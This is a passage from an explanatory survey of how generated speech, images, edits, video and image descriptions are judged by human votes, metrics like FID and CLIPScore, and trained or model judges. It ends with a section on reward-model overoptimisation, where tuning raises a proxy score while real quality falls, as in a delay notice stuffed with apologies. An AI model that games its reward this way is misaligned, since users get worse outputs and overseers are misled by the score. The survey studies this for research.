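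*Voice Showdown* (Gosai, Gu and colleagues, 2026) inserts occasional blind comparisons into people's everyday voice chats. It gives both models new voices of the same gender, so that users can't recognise the model they were already talking to. It also holds back the faster reply until the slower one is ready, so that neither model can win on speed, although a caller would notice a slow reply. In the ranking described in Artificial Analysis' *Announcing the Speech Agent Arena* (2026), paid participants make two live calls about the same task, and models that answer sooner tend to rank higher.

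OpenAI's GPT Realtime 1.5 scored 42 points below its predecessor in the Voice Showdown ranking but 56 points above it in the Speech Agent Arena ranking. Voice Showdown includes short, noisy requests in more than 60 languages, which this model often misheard, while the Arena uses assigned tasks such as booking a dental appointment. A company whose customers call from noisy places should probably give more weight to the Voice Showdown result.

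The Arena also checks whether the assistant completed the task. On Artificial Analysis' *Speech Agent Arena Leaderboard*, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, on its minimal setting, was the most preferred model, with 1,046 points, but completed only 74.6% of tasks. Grok Voice Think Fast 2.0 had 908 points and completed 94.7%. On the usual scale, the 138-point gap means callers would choose the Gemini model in about 69% of decisive comparisons. Artificial Analysis notes that some calls sounded successful even though the final action had failed, and a caller who votes right after hanging up can't know that an appointment, for example, was never booked.

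### Two judges of spoken dialogue

In *AudioJudge*, Manakul, Gan and colleagues (2026) prompted existing audio models to act as judges, rather than training one, and checked the verdicts against people's. One of their tests, SpeakBench, has 82 spoken requests that call for a particular delivery, such as a bedtime story in a whisper. Four annotators, recruited from the research group and its collaborators, made 508 comparisons between replies from 13 systems. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the words, the delivery and the sound quality separately, and the majority verdict decided each comparison. The resulting ranking of systems correlated at 0.91 with the annotators' ranking.

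Audio models were much worse at judging single pairs of clips than at ranking systems. With a basic prompt, GPT-4o Audio identified the faster of two clips from the same speaker 46.9% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. The best prompt raised this to 63.7%, while people were right 77.8% of the time. The ranking of systems could still be accurate because the systems differed widely, with win rates from 12% to 80% in human judgments.

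The judges also showed the familiar biases toward length and position. In a test that used spoken versions of Chatbot Arena answers, GPT-4o Audio preferred the longer answer in 49.3% of the pairs that people had called ties, and the shorter in 37.9%. When it compared speaking rates, it picked the second clip in both orders for 49.2% of pairs. The judges' rankings in the Arena test correlated with people's at up to 0.93, but those people had read the answers, and the cross-modal study found that listeners may choose differently.

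In *SageLM*, Ge, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a judge from Qwen2.5-Omni-7B on synthetic data. The 316,544 training items on content came from written answers that were rated by GPT-4 and then converted to speech. Only 4,270 items concerned delivery, for example by pairing a voice that sounded happy, as instructed, with one that sounded sad.

SageLM's reported agreement with people is 82.79%, compared with 75.37% for a chain of Whisper and GPT-4o. This measure gives half credit for some mismatches, such as calling a tie when people picked a winner. SageLM's exact matches averaged about 71%. Both SageLM figures cover four questions about content, such as helpfulness and truthfulness, so they are weak evidence of how well it judges a voice. On separate items about delivery, it matched the labels 83–99% of the time, but many of those items contrasted voices as different as a man's and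 a woman's.

The best evidence for judging the audio directly comes from a comparison of two real speech models, Kimi-Audio and Qwen2.5-Omni. SageLM, which judges the audio itself, exactly matched people's verdicts in 81.0% of cases, compared with 53.8% when Whisper transcribed the speech and GPT-4o judged the transcripts. Whisper often mistranscribed Kimi-Audio because of its pace and intonation, so GPT-4o unfairly favoured Qwen2.5-Omni.

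SageLM receives the user's request as text, so it can't assess whether a reply suits the user's tone of voice. Its agreement with people fell slightly as replies got longer. Ge and colleagues don't report testing it with the order of the replies swapped, so its position bias is unknown.

### Sounding human and being good to talk to

A customer-service agent that sounds bored and curt can still sound perfectly human. *Human-Likeness and Conversational Preference Diverge for Synthesized Agent Speech in Customer-Service Calls* (Girard, D'Avirro and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested whether people want to talk to the voices they find most human.

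In one study, researchers took 120 turns from calls in which actors improvised as customer-service agents. Six commercial text-to-speech systems, each using eight voices, read the transcripts with no information about the rest of the call. The researchers played all the clips through a simulated phone line to reduce differences in audio quality. Listeners heard the customer's previous remark and then two agents giving the same reply. Half of the listeners said which agent sounded more like a real person, and the other half said which they would prefer to talk to.

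In the first study, 455 listeners made 13,649 choices between the systems. Cartesia was at or near the top on both questions and OpenAI was last on both, but the other four changed order:

| System | Chance of beating an average system on human-likeness | Chance of beating an average system on preference |
|---|---|---|
| Rime | 68% | 49% |
| Deepgram | 55% | 40% |
| ElevenLabs | 51% | 61% |
| Google | 33% | 49% |

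(ElevenLabs' change was not statistically significant.) Differences between voices from the same system were about three-quarters as large as differences between systems, so a fair test needs several voices from each system.

In the second study, 199 listeners made 5,868 choices between a synthetic voice and the actor's own recording. They chose the synthetic voice 19% of the time when asked which sounded more human, and 36% of the time when asked which they preferred. Some of that difference may arise because people choose less consistently on matters of taste, which would move any result towards 50%. But inconsistency wouldn't explain why the systems changed order in the first study. Cartesia's voices did best in the second study. Listeners preferred them to the actors 49% of the time (95% interval 42–57%), though they still found the actors more human.

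The automatic naturalness scores predicted human judgments poorly. Clips with higher UTMOS or UTMOSv2 scores were less likely to win on human-likeness. A third predictor, NISQA, showed no relationship with human-likeness, and none of the three reliably predicted which agent people wanted to talk to. All three rated the actors below every synthetic system. The scores failed in the same ways on the original audio, so the phone line did not cause these failures.

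If the transit company used UTMOS to pick its preference pairs, it might teach its assistant to sound slightly less human, and it would have no reason to expect callers to like it more. Accurate ratings of human-likeness wouldn't help either, because Rime's voices would score far higher than Google's, while listeners choosing an agent to talk to liked the two about equally. The company would do better to ask listeners which agent they would rather talk to and build its pairs from their answers.

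Listeners favoured faster speech and fewer pauses between clauses on both questions, and more varied pitch when choosing whom to talk to. These correlations suggest what to adjust, but Girard and colleagues didn't tune a model to see whether changing its pace or pitch would win more votes.

The tests compared only the voice. Actors supplied the words, so the results may not carry over to replies from a language model, which can differ in wording and style. Listeners judged single turns in someone else's call, without interruptions or delays, and had no problem of their own to solve. All were native English speakers living in the United States. A lively voice that listeners prefer for one sentence might become irritating after ten minutes, especially to a caller still waiting for a bus.

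## How are generated images, video and answers about images judged?

Pictures made from the same prompt are harder to compare than voices reading the same notice, because the pictures may have almost nothing in common. Suppose the transit company tests image generators with the prompt "two red cups left of a blue book". One picture could pass for a photograph but has three cups. Another has the right objects but flat lighting, and a third is a lovely painting with the book on the wrong side.

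Which image generator is best depends on whether a company cares about realism, attractiveness or how well the picture matches the prompt. An overall vote combines all three. Researchers have long known that one number can't capture every quality of an image. *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) describes HEIM, an earlier benchmark that rated 26 image generators on twelve dimensions, including originality and bias. But for years most papers relied on two measures, and neither can show which of two pictures people would prefer.

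### Fréchet inception distance

The older measure is Fréchet inception distance (FID), which *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017) introduced to evaluate an early family of image generators. FID compares a whole set of generated images with a set of real ones. Inception, a network trained to recognise objects in photographs, turns each image into a list of 2,048 numbers. A program then calculates the average list (μ) and the covariance matrix (Σ), which records how the numbers vary together, for the real images (r) and the generated ones (g):

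FID = |μr − μg|² + Tr(Σr + Σg − 2(ΣrΣg)^½)

Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A lower FID is better, and two sets of images with the same averages and covariances score zero. If Inception gave only one number per image, FID would be the squared difference between the two averages plus the squared difference between the two standard deviations. For example, if the real images had an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, and the generated ones had 6 and 1, FID would be 1 + 1 = 2. The standard deviation term penalises a generator whose pictures are all alike.

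The FID formula doesn't include the prompt. If we swapped the prompts for the picture of the cups and a picture of a bus, neither picture would match its prompt, but FID would stay the same. FID also can't compare two single pictures, because one picture has no spread.

FID has problems even as a measure of realism. Inception was trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted by object, and *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) reviews evidence that FID can mislead on images unlike those. On faces, for example, it rated diffusion models less favorably than human viewers did. Differences in FID may also be invisible to people. In *One-Step Offline Distillation of Diffusion-based Models via Koopman Modeling* (2025), 30 people compared ten pairs of collages from two generators with different FIDs and could hardly tell which collage in each pair was more realistic. *BAFIS* (2026)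 found that FID conflicted with people's votes on image quality, in which the generator DALL-E 3 consistently came last.

FID can be especially misleading after preference tuning. *Direct Diffusion Score Preference Optimization via Stepwise Contrastive Policy-Pair Supervision* (2025) reports that every preference-tuning method it tested worsened FID, raising it above the untuned model's 13.05. The tuning used prompts from DiffusionDB, a collection of requests users had typed into an image generator, while FID compared the results with everyday photographs. The researchers attribute part of the rise to that mismatch. If users like dramatic lighting, a model that learns to produce it makes images less like everyday photographs, so its FID gets worse even though users are happier.

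### CLIPScore

CLIP is a model that OpenAI trained to match pictures with their captions. It turns a picture and a text into embeddings, which point in similar directions when the two belong together. *CLIPScore* (2021) used it to judge captions without needing a human-written caption for comparison, and developers later used the same score to judge pictures. With c as the embedding of the text and v as that of the picture, *A Conformal Risk Control Framework for Granular Word Assessment and Uncertainty Calibration* (2025) gives the formula as:

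CLIPScore = 2.5 × max(cos(c, v), 0)

If the cosine for the cups picture is 0.32, its score is 0.80.

Unlike FID, CLIPScore gives each picture its own score and takes the prompt into account. But CLIP is weak at working out how the parts of a sentence fit together. "Two red cups left of a blue book" and "two blue cups left of a red book" contain the same words, so a picture with the colours swapped may score almost as well as a correct one. CLIPScore also wasn't designed to measure appeal. In *HPSv3*, Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) used CLIP to predict which of two pictures people had chosen. It was right 48.6% of the time on their new test, slightly worse than guessing.

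Combining the two older measures, FID and CLIPScore, doesn't fix their problems. *Evaluating Text-to-Image and Text-to-Video Synthesis with a Conditional Fréchet Distance* (2025) describes a weighted sum of the two, with weights chosen to work well on one dataset. On a second dataset, the sum's accuracy at ranking models fell to 30%, below that of either measure alone. The paper instead proposes a version of the Fréchet distance that takes the prompts into account.

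### Scorers trained on people's choices

A preference scorer is a reward model for images. The best-known early ones were ImageReward, PickScore and HPSv2. All three were built on CLIP or a similar model and trained on comparisons collected in 2023 or earlier.

Ma's team argued that those comparisons had become too narrow, because most of the pictures came from older generators. The team's dataset for HPSv3 has 1.17 million comparisons, with pictures from 16 models. It also includes high-quality photographs, so that the scorer learns to recognize quality above that of the best generated images. Annotators first had to match professional artists' choices on at least 16 of 20 trial pairs. Between 9 and 19 people then judged each pair, and the team kept only pairs with high agreement. Another part of the data comes from choices made by users of the image generator Midjourney.

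HPSv3 also accounts for uncertainty by predicting a bell curve of possible scores for each picture and averaging the Bradley–Terry probability over both curves. If one picture scores 2 and another scores 1, the first has a 73% chance of being preferred when there is no uncertainty, but about a 68% chance when each score has a standard deviation of 1. During training, this limits how much the scorer learns from pairs that may be mislabeled.

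That refinement raised accuracy on the new test only slightly, from 76.3% to 76.9%. The underlying model mattered far more. HPSv3 is built on Qwen2-VL, a 7-billion-parameter language model that takes in images, and the same training applied to CLIP reached only 63.5%.

| Scorer | Comparisons in its dataset | Accuracy on Pick-a-Pic (PickScore's data) | Accuracy on HPDv2 (HPSv2's data) | Accuracy on HPDv3 (HPSv3's data) |
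|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, for comparison | None | 60.8% | 65.1% | 48.6% |
| ImageReward | 137,000 | 61.1% | 74.0% | 58.6% |
| PickScore | 584,000 | 70.5% | 79.8% | 65.6% |
| HPSv2 | 798,000 | 63.8% | 83.3% | 65.3% |
| HPSv3 | 1.17 million | 72.8% | 85.4% | 76.9% |

Scorers tend to do best on choices collected in the same way as their training data. PickScore beats HPSv2 by nearly seven points on PickScore's own test but loses on HPSv2's. HPSv3's 11.6-point lead over HPSv2 in the table's last column is therefore probably inflated. *RubricRM* (Kan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the scorers on tests built by other groups. HPSv3 led HPSv2 by 5.2 points on the text-to-image part of Multimodal RewardBench 2 (60.2% against 55.0%) and by 2.1 points on GenAI-Bench, which uses votes from a public site.

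As with language-model judges, ranking whole models is easier than judging single pairs of outputs. Across 11 image generators, HPSv3's ranking had a correlation of 0.94 with people's, compared with 0.87 for HPSv2 and 0.30 for CLIP. A high correlation was easier to reach because the 11 included a clearly weak model, Stable Diffusion 2.0, whose average HPSv3 score was −0.24 while the leaders scored above 10.

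Developers also use scorers to pick the best of several pictures. Ma's team used HPSv3 to choose among four generators for each prompt, then repeatedly used it to pick the best picture in a batch and generated variations on that picture. In a test with 100 prompts, people preferred the results to those chosen with ImageReward 87% of the time. The same procedure with PickScore produced oversaturated colours, a mild example of the flaws that can appear when pictures are optimised for a scorer.

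### Checking for two red cups

None of these scorers reports whether there are two cups. Tests of prompt faithfulness break the request into facts and check them.

GenEval, a benchmark from 2023, uses an object detector, a program that draws a box around each object it recognises and labels it. For the company's prompt, a program built on the same principle would work through the picture like this:

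1. The detector finds two boxes labelled "cup" and one labelled "book", so the number of objects is right.
2. A second model looks at the contents of each box and classifies the cups as red and the book as blue.
3. The centres of the cups are 150 and 270 pixels from the left edge and the centre of the book is at 600, so both cups are on the left.

The picture passes. If one cup's centre were at 700, the picture would fail, even though everything else was correct. A developer can see exactly why, which is the main advantage of this approach. But the detector may miss a cup half hidden behind the other, and it can only find the kinds of object it was trained to detect. It would also pass a cup with two handles fused together.

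Other tests have a vision-language model answer questions about the generated image. In TIFA (2023), a language model turns the prompt into several questions, and the score is the share that the vision-language model answers as expected. VQAScore (2024) uses one question, whether the image shows the whole prompt, and the score is the probability that the model assigns to "yes". GenEval 2 uses more complicated prompts than GenEval and, like GenEval, checks their parts separately.

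A picture's score can depend heavily on how the test combines its answers. Suppose the model gives these probabilities for the picture with one misplaced cup: 0.99 that there is a book, 0.97 that it is blue, 0.95 that there are exactly two cups, 0.96 that they are red, and 0.30 that both are on the left. The average is 0.83, which makes the picture look nearly right. Multiplying the probabilities gives 0.26, which better reflects the chance that the picture satisfies the entire request. The average is useful for showing partial progress, such as when tuning has taught an image model to count objects but not to place them correctly.

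All this depends on whether the model can recognize what it is asked about, and left and right have been a weak point. *What Makes a Good Generated Image?* (Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson, AAAI 2026) tested whether models could tell if two household objects stood in the direction that a prompt stated. A person was right 99% of the time, GPT-4o 75.2% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 71.0%. A small model trained for the task reached 91.2%, so models can learn it. The two general models date from 2024, and current ones may do much better. The company can check by testing its judge on a hundred pictures with known layouts.

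### What people and models respond to

Raters may prefer another picture to one that passes every check. The main purpose of the AAAI study was to find out which qualities go with an overall preference. More than 40 AI researchers compared pairs of pictures from 14 open models. A single rater judged each pair on aesthetics, visual glitches, anatomy, composition, style, and whether the requested objects were present, and also gave an overall verdict.

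The overall verdict correlated most strongly with aesthetics, and strongly with every other quality except the presence of the requested objects. Parthasarathy's team suggests that the presence of these objects may matter relatively little to people. Alternatively, the 14 models, which were among the best open ones, may usually have drawn the right objects, so that this quality seldom distinguished the two pictures. The strong correlations could also be partly a halo effect, since someone who has already decided that a picture is better may rate it higher on everything.

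GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also linked aesthetics to their overall verdicts. Claude gave more weight than people did to the requested objects, and GPT-4o's judgments of the separate qualities were only weakly related to one another. The study's description of the models' overall verdicts as well aligned with people's is generous, since the highest kappa of any judge was GPT-4o's 0.18. PickScore, a far smaller model, had a kappa of 0.16. When the team compared its raters with college students on some of the pairs, kappa ranged from 0.34 to 0.70 across the qualities.

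Models did little better than chance at judging whether human figures were anatomically correct. The test used rendered 3D figures, half of them with impossible joint positions. A person was right 78.2% of the time. No general model did better than 52%, and training a model for the task raised this only to 57.6%. The models tended to reject figures that were running or kicking a ball. Asking them to estimate the joint angles first didn't help, although the angles they gave were reasonable.

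A judge that states its criteria at least lets a developer see how it weighs them. Kan's team trained RubricRM to write a rubric for each prompt, with weights that add up to 1, and then score both pictures from 0 to 4 on each criterion. Suppose the rubric for the cups gives 0.4 to their number and colour, 0.3 to their position and 0.3 to the look of the picture. An attractive picture with the cups on the wrong side scores 4, 0 and 4, for a weighted total of 2.8. A plainer but correct one scores 4, 4 and 2, for a total of 3.4, and wins. With weights of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, the same scores would give totals of 3.2 and 3.0 and the attractive picture would win, so someone still has to decide whether the weights are sensible.

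Two judges, RubricRM and Gemini 3.1 Pro, agreed with people on 74.1% and 73.9% of pairs in GenAI-Bench. Kan and colleagues then had three experts label the pairs again and kept only those where all three agreed with the original label. On the remaining pairs, both judges' accuracy rose to about 84.5%. Many of their apparent mistakes were therefore on pairs where the experts disagreed with each other or the original label was doubtful.

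### Editing a picture

Suppose the company has a good picture of the cups and asks for the left one to be made green. The editor can fail to change it, or can make the cup green but also turn the book purple or redraw the whole table. A judge therefore needs the original, the instruction and the result, and has to check what stayed the same as well as what changed.

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ReasonEdit*, compared automatic scores with human ratings of edited pictures. The table gives rank correlations:

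| Measure | Visual quality | Following the instruction | Preserving the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| LPIPS | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.74 |
| CLIPScore | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| PickScore | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| VQAScore | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| ImageReward | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.40 |
| ReasonEdit | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

LPIPS uses a neural network to measure how different two pictures are, so it is fairly good at detecting unwanted changes. But an image editor that returned the original unchanged would get a perfect LPIPS score. The other older measures are poor at everything here, which is unsurprising, since they were designed to compare a picture with text rather than with another picture.

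The last row needs more caution because ReasonEdit was trained on ratings from the same collection. Its correlation on a different benchmark, IEQA, was 0.58, and the next best was 0.50. On the ImagenHub benchmark it reached 0.76 while no other judge in the comparison exceeded 0.42, a gap large enough that another group needs to check the result.

For *EditReward*, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) asked trained annotators to score each image edit from 1 to 4 on following the instruction, which included leaving everything else unchanged, and from 1 to 4 on visual quality. The scores yielded more than 200,000 preference pairs. Agreement between annotators (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.67 for instruction following and 0.60 for visual quality, well above the figures that are common for text. The training data also includes some ties. If one edit follows the instruction better and the other looks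 better, the pair appears twice, once with each edit as the winner, so that the scoring model has to learn that each edit has a strength.

EditReward matched people's verdicts on 65.7% of GenAI-Bench's editing pairs, against 59.6% for GPT-5 and 25.9% for guessing. Ranking several edits at once is much harder. On the team's own benchmark, where a judge has to get every comparison within a group right, EditReward succeeded with 11.5% of groups of four and GPT-5 with 12.8%. (Guessing gives about 1%.)

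Wu and colleagues then used EditReward to choose training data for an editing model, Step1X-Edit. Training on all 46,000 examples raised its score on English instructions from 6.44 to 6.78 out of 10, and training on only the best 20,000 raised it to 7.09. The gain came from better instruction following, while visual quality slipped from 7.00 to 6.93. On Chinese instructions, the filtered data only brought the model back to about where it had started (7.00 against 6.98). GPT-4o gave all these scores, so they don't show directly that people would notice an improvement.

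Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EditScore*, trained a scorer on marks from GPT-4.1 instead of people. EditScore marks each edit for consistency with the instruction and the original, and separately for visual quality. It then takes the geometric mean:

overall score = √(consistency × quality)

An image-editing model that returns a flawless original unchanged, instead of making the requested edit, might score 0 for consistency and 25 for quality. The arithmetic mean of those scores is 12.5, but the geometric mean is 0.

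Luo's team checked the scorer against 3,072 expert preferences. This test and Wu's benchmark are both called EditReward-Bench, so readers need to check which one a paper means. Two experts discussed each set of edits until they agreed, which reduces careless errors but hides differences of taste. GPT-5 matched their preferences 77.7% of the time on following the prompt, but only 66.9% on preserving the rest of the picture. Spotting a small unwanted change seems harder than confirming a requested one. Averaging four runs of the largest EditScore model gave 73.5% agreement on preservation and 76.3% on overall quality, where GPT-5 had 75.5%.

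Human labels may be worth their cost. Kan and colleagues tested both 7-billion-parameter scorers on Luo's benchmark, and EditReward averaged 78.3% to EditScore's 61.9%, even though EditScore's developers built the benchmark. The labels may not explain the whole gap, because EditScore made only one pass and the two scorers also differ in design. RubricRM's editing version scored 85.6%, higher than both of them and Gemini 3.1 Pro (81.6%).

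EditScore was still useful in training. Reinforcement learning with its 7-billion-parameter version as the reward raised the editing model OmniGen2's score on a standard benchmark from 6.28 to 6.68, while using a general model ten times larger as the reward raised it only to 6.42. Luo and colleagues also compared versions of EditScore trained on scores from GPT-4.1 and from GPT-5. GPT-5's scores were more accurate, but the editor trained with the GPT-4.1 version did slightly better, whichever of the two models did the final judging. The researchers attribute this to the wider spread of GPT-4.1's scores, which gave the editor a clearer signal about which attempts were better. The differences were under 0.1 points, so this result is tentative.

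### Motion, consistency and sound

A video can fail even when every frame would pass as a picture. In a ten-second clip of a number 14 bus, for example, the number might change to 41 for half a second. At 24 frames a second, 228 of the 240 frames would be correct, so a program that checks each frame and averages the results would give the clip 95%, but a viewer would see the number flicker and think the clip was broken.

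The simplest measure for video is Fréchet video distance, which adapts FID. It uses the same formula, but the numbers come from a network trained on video clips, so they reflect movement as well as appearance. It has the same limits as FID because it compares whole sets of clips and does not account for the prompt.

VBench, a widely used set of tests for generated video, scores different qualities separately. To measure whether a subject such as a bus stays the same throughout a clip, it compares a neural network's description of the subject from frame to frame. To measure motion, it estimates how far the parts of the picture move. The two scores have to be read together, because a clip in which nothing moves is perfectly consistent. A developer who built preference pairs from the consistency score alone would train the model to make clips with little or no movement.

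When a video has sound, the timing of the sound also matters. The picture and the splash from the burst water main can both be realistic, but the splash can come a second late. Scoring the soundtrack and the pictures separately would miss this.

There is less evidence about how well automatic judges agree with viewers on video than on still pictures. Kan and colleagues left video out of RubricRM because judging consistency over time would need further criteria and new ways of scoring them. Omni-Reward's overall accuracy is a poor measure of accuracy on video, since most of its nine tasks involve other kinds of output. Arena's video ranking uses human votes instead of an automatic judge, but only one person votes on each pair, so it can't show how often two viewers would agree. The company would benefit from having several people watch each pair of its own clips and asking them separately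 about movement, faithfulness to the request and sound. It could then see which of these an automatic judge gets right.

### Describing what isn't there

Some models take a picture as input and respond in text. Given the picture of the cups and the book, such a model might write, "Two red cups stand beside a blue book and a silver spoon on a wooden table." The sentence reads well, but the picture has no spoon in it.

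CHAIR, a measure from 2018, counts such inventions. A program picks out the objects that a description mentions and compares them with a list of what is in the picture:

CHAIR per object = invented objects mentioned ÷ all objects mentioned

CHAIR per description = descriptions with at least one invented object ÷ all descriptions

The example mentions cups, a book, a spoon and a table, so its rate per object is one in four, or 25%. The original version recognises only 80 kinds of everyday object, so it would miss an invented teabag. It also doesn't check colours or positions.

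POPE (2023) instead tests models with direct questions, such as "Is there a spoon in the image?" Half the questions are about objects that are present. The absent objects are chosen at random, from those common in general, or, in the hardest version, from those that often appear alongside the objects in the picture, as spoons do with cups. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, can be misleading. A model that always answers yes gets 67%, because it is right half the time and finds every object that is present. Researchers therefore also report how often a model answers yes. A model can also do well on POPE and still invent objects when writing freely, such as a spoon that it would correctly say is absent if asked.

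Preference votes can favour descriptions that contain invented details. A voter may glance at the picture and pick the description that seems more thorough. Extra details make a description look more careful, but each one may be wrong. If 3% of the objects a model mentions are invented, and the errors are independent, a description with five objects has a 14% chance of containing at least one invention. With 20 objects the chance is 46%. A model that learned from such votes to write four times as much would therefore mislead far more readers, even though its CHAIR rate per object hadn't changed. A model can also lower both the rate per object and the share of descriptions with an invention by mentioning only obvious objects, such as the cups. A fair comparison of a model before and after tuning should therefore also report how many real objects it mentions.

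It helps to ask people about accuracy separately, as Chen's team did. ReasonEdit also writes an explanation of what is right and wrong with an edited picture. To tune it, the team collected nearly 114,000 such explanations from nine models. Trained raters scored each one for logic, usefulness and accuracy, including whether it invented details. A reward model learned to predict these ratings, and reinforcement learning then trained ReasonEdit to raise the predicted scores. Accuracy counted for 40% of the reward, and logic and usefulness for 30% each.

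Researchers can also use the ratings to check automatic judges of text about images. CLIPScore, a metric made for judging captions, had a rank correlation of only 0.07 with people's accuracy ratings. Gemini 3 Flash reached 0.86, and the team's own reward model reached 0.93.

After reinforcement learning, ReasonEdit's scores for edits correlated more closely with people's (0.93, up from 0.90), and its explanations shared more words with reference explanations. These results are encouraging, but they don't establish that the tuned model makes up fewer details. Word overlap can rise because a model has picked up the style of the references, and a single false detail hardly affects it. Chen and colleagues could have settled this by having people count the false statements before and after tuning.

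Real questions about pictures are often vaguer than those in tests. Choi, Son and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Leave Unsaid*, collected 653 of them from Korean online forums, such as "How do I remove this?" with a photo of a ceiling hook. Each comes with a checklist of one to five points that a good answer should cover, and GPT-5 Mini gives full, half or no credit for each point. GPT-5 scored 48.0%. When the researchers rewrote the questions to spell out what the user meant, it scored 57.6%, and the much smaller GPT-5 Nano doubled its score from 21.2% to 43.0%. (The low scores are partly by design, since the team had removed questions that earlier models answered well.)

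These checklists reward an answer for what it should contain, which suits users who want help with a ceiling hook. Most of the points don't cover false statements, so a reply about the hook could earn full marks while telling the user to loosen a screw that isn't in the photo.

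## Do scores keep their meaning when models are trained to raise them?

A checklist that gives full marks to advice about an imaginary screw does limited harm in a one-off test but far more as a training reward, because training makes high-scoring replies more common regardless of why they scored well. Overoptimisation means raising a measured score until the quality it was meant to measure stops improving or falls.

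The transit company's reward model could learn to score apologies too highly even if its training data is sound. Most of the notices that passengers compared have one apology or none, and passengers tend to prefer those with one. Once tuning has raised the number to three and then five, the reward model still scores the notices highly, but passengers like them less because they want to know about the bus.

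Not every error causes a fall. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, consider a reward model whose score is the true quality plus random noise. If the two are independent and follow bell curves, then on average:

true gain = gain in score × variance of quality ÷ (variance of quality + variance of noise)

When quality and the reward model's errors have equal variances, half of every gain in score is a gain in quality. Quality therefore keeps rising during tuning, but more slowly than the score. It falls only if the errors get worse as outputs become less like the training data, as they do with the apologies.

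### The curves of 2022

Gao's team at OpenAI used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges, because measuring the fall with people would have taken a huge number of labels. The gold model labelled 100,000 comparisons, which the team used to train smaller reward models. The team then optimised a language model against each smaller model and tracked the gold model's score of its outputs.

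The team measured how far each language model had moved by its divergence from the starting model. Divergence is the average, over the tuned model's outputs, of the logarithm of how many times likelier each output has become. If tuning typically makes the notices a model writes three times as likely as before, the divergence is about log 3, or 1.1 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). With d as the square root of the divergence, these curves fitted the gain in gold score:

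best-of-N sampling: gain = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gain = d(α − β log d)

Here α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how strongly the reward model's errors reduce it. Both depend on the method and the reward model. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. For example, if α were 1 and β were 0.25, the gain would peak at a divergence of 4 nats (d = 2) and disappear at 16 nats (d = 4). The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1).

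The team chose the best-of-N formula using values of N up to 1,000, then confirmed it up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so they could withstand more optimisation. A penalty on divergence had only the same effect as stopping early.

### How far best-of-N moves a model

For best-of-N sampling, the usual formula for divergence needs only N:

divergence = log N − (N − 1)/N

The derivation ranks all possible outputs by reward and uses u for an output's position, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A single random output is equally likely to fall anywhere in this range. The best of N has density N·u^(N−1) at u, which is also the ratio of an output's probability under best-of-N to its probability under a single draw. Averaged over best-of-N outputs, the logarithm of this ratio is log N plus (N − 1) times the average of log u, which is −1/N.

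For N = 16, the divergence is 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.84 nats, so d = 1.35. For N = 1,000 it is only 5.9 nats, because each doubling of N adds at most about 0.7 nats.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is an upper bound. For example, if a model has two equally likely outputs, best-of-N can at most double the probability of the better one, so the divergence is at most log 2, or 0.69 nats, for any N. The formula is accurate when the model rarely produces the same output twice, which is a safe assumption for essays but less safe for one-line delay notices.

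Divergence is also a poor basis for comparing methods. In Gao's experiments, reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than best-of-N to reach the same gold score, so a limit of 4 nats that suits one method may be quite wrong for the other.

### What later work found

DPO has the same problem, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tuned models of three sizes with DPO and two related methods, and had GPT-4 judge the models' summaries. Win rates rose and then fell as divergence grew. Models with the loosest limits on divergence often peaked after only a quarter of the training data. The reinforcement-learning curve fitted these results well, but a simple quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the exact formula matters less than the rise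 and fall. The largest model showed little or no decline with one of the methods, IPO.

The amount of preference data also limits how far tuning can usefully go. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proved for a simplified model of the problem that:

gain ≤ σ√(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

K is the divergence, M the number of comparisons, σ the spread of true quality, and p the share of all possible outputs that would suit a given prompt. With 5,000 comparisons and p at 1%, the second term in the minimum is 4.6, so the bound stops rising at a divergence of 4.6 nats. With ten times as many comparisons, it stops rising at 6.9 nats, but the largest possible gain is only about 22% higher. Nobody can measure p directly, so the company can't calculate its stopping point this way. It can still expect more data to justify somewhat more tuning, with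 slowly diminishing returns.

Aouad and colleagues then trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and used them for best-of-N. The peak gain grew roughly with the square root of log M, as predicted. For the smallest reward model, growth proportional to log M fitted almost as well, so the experiment is stronger evidence against fast growth than for the precise formula.

A stopping point that suits one model may not suit another. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained story-writing models on the verdicts of smaller judges, while a 32-billion-parameter judge trained on Reddit votes provided the reference ratings. With one type of judge, the 8-billion-parameter story-writer peaked around step 130 and the 4-billion-parameter one around step 320. The two smallest were still near their best when the recorded runs ended at about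 step 460. Gao's team had found that models of two sizes peaked at almost the same divergence. The findings may be compatible, since a larger model could reach the same divergence in fewer steps, but copying a training schedule from a small model to a large one would be unwise.

Stopping too early can also keep the reference rating lower than it could be. When Raychev and colleagues loosened the limit on divergence from an estimated 0.06 nats to 0.9, the peak reference rating rose from 357 to 1,122.

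In all four sets of experiments, a model supplied the "true" quality. The experiments show convincingly that one model's score can rise while another's falls, but they don't show whether people would have noticed.

### A clear voice that listeners disliked

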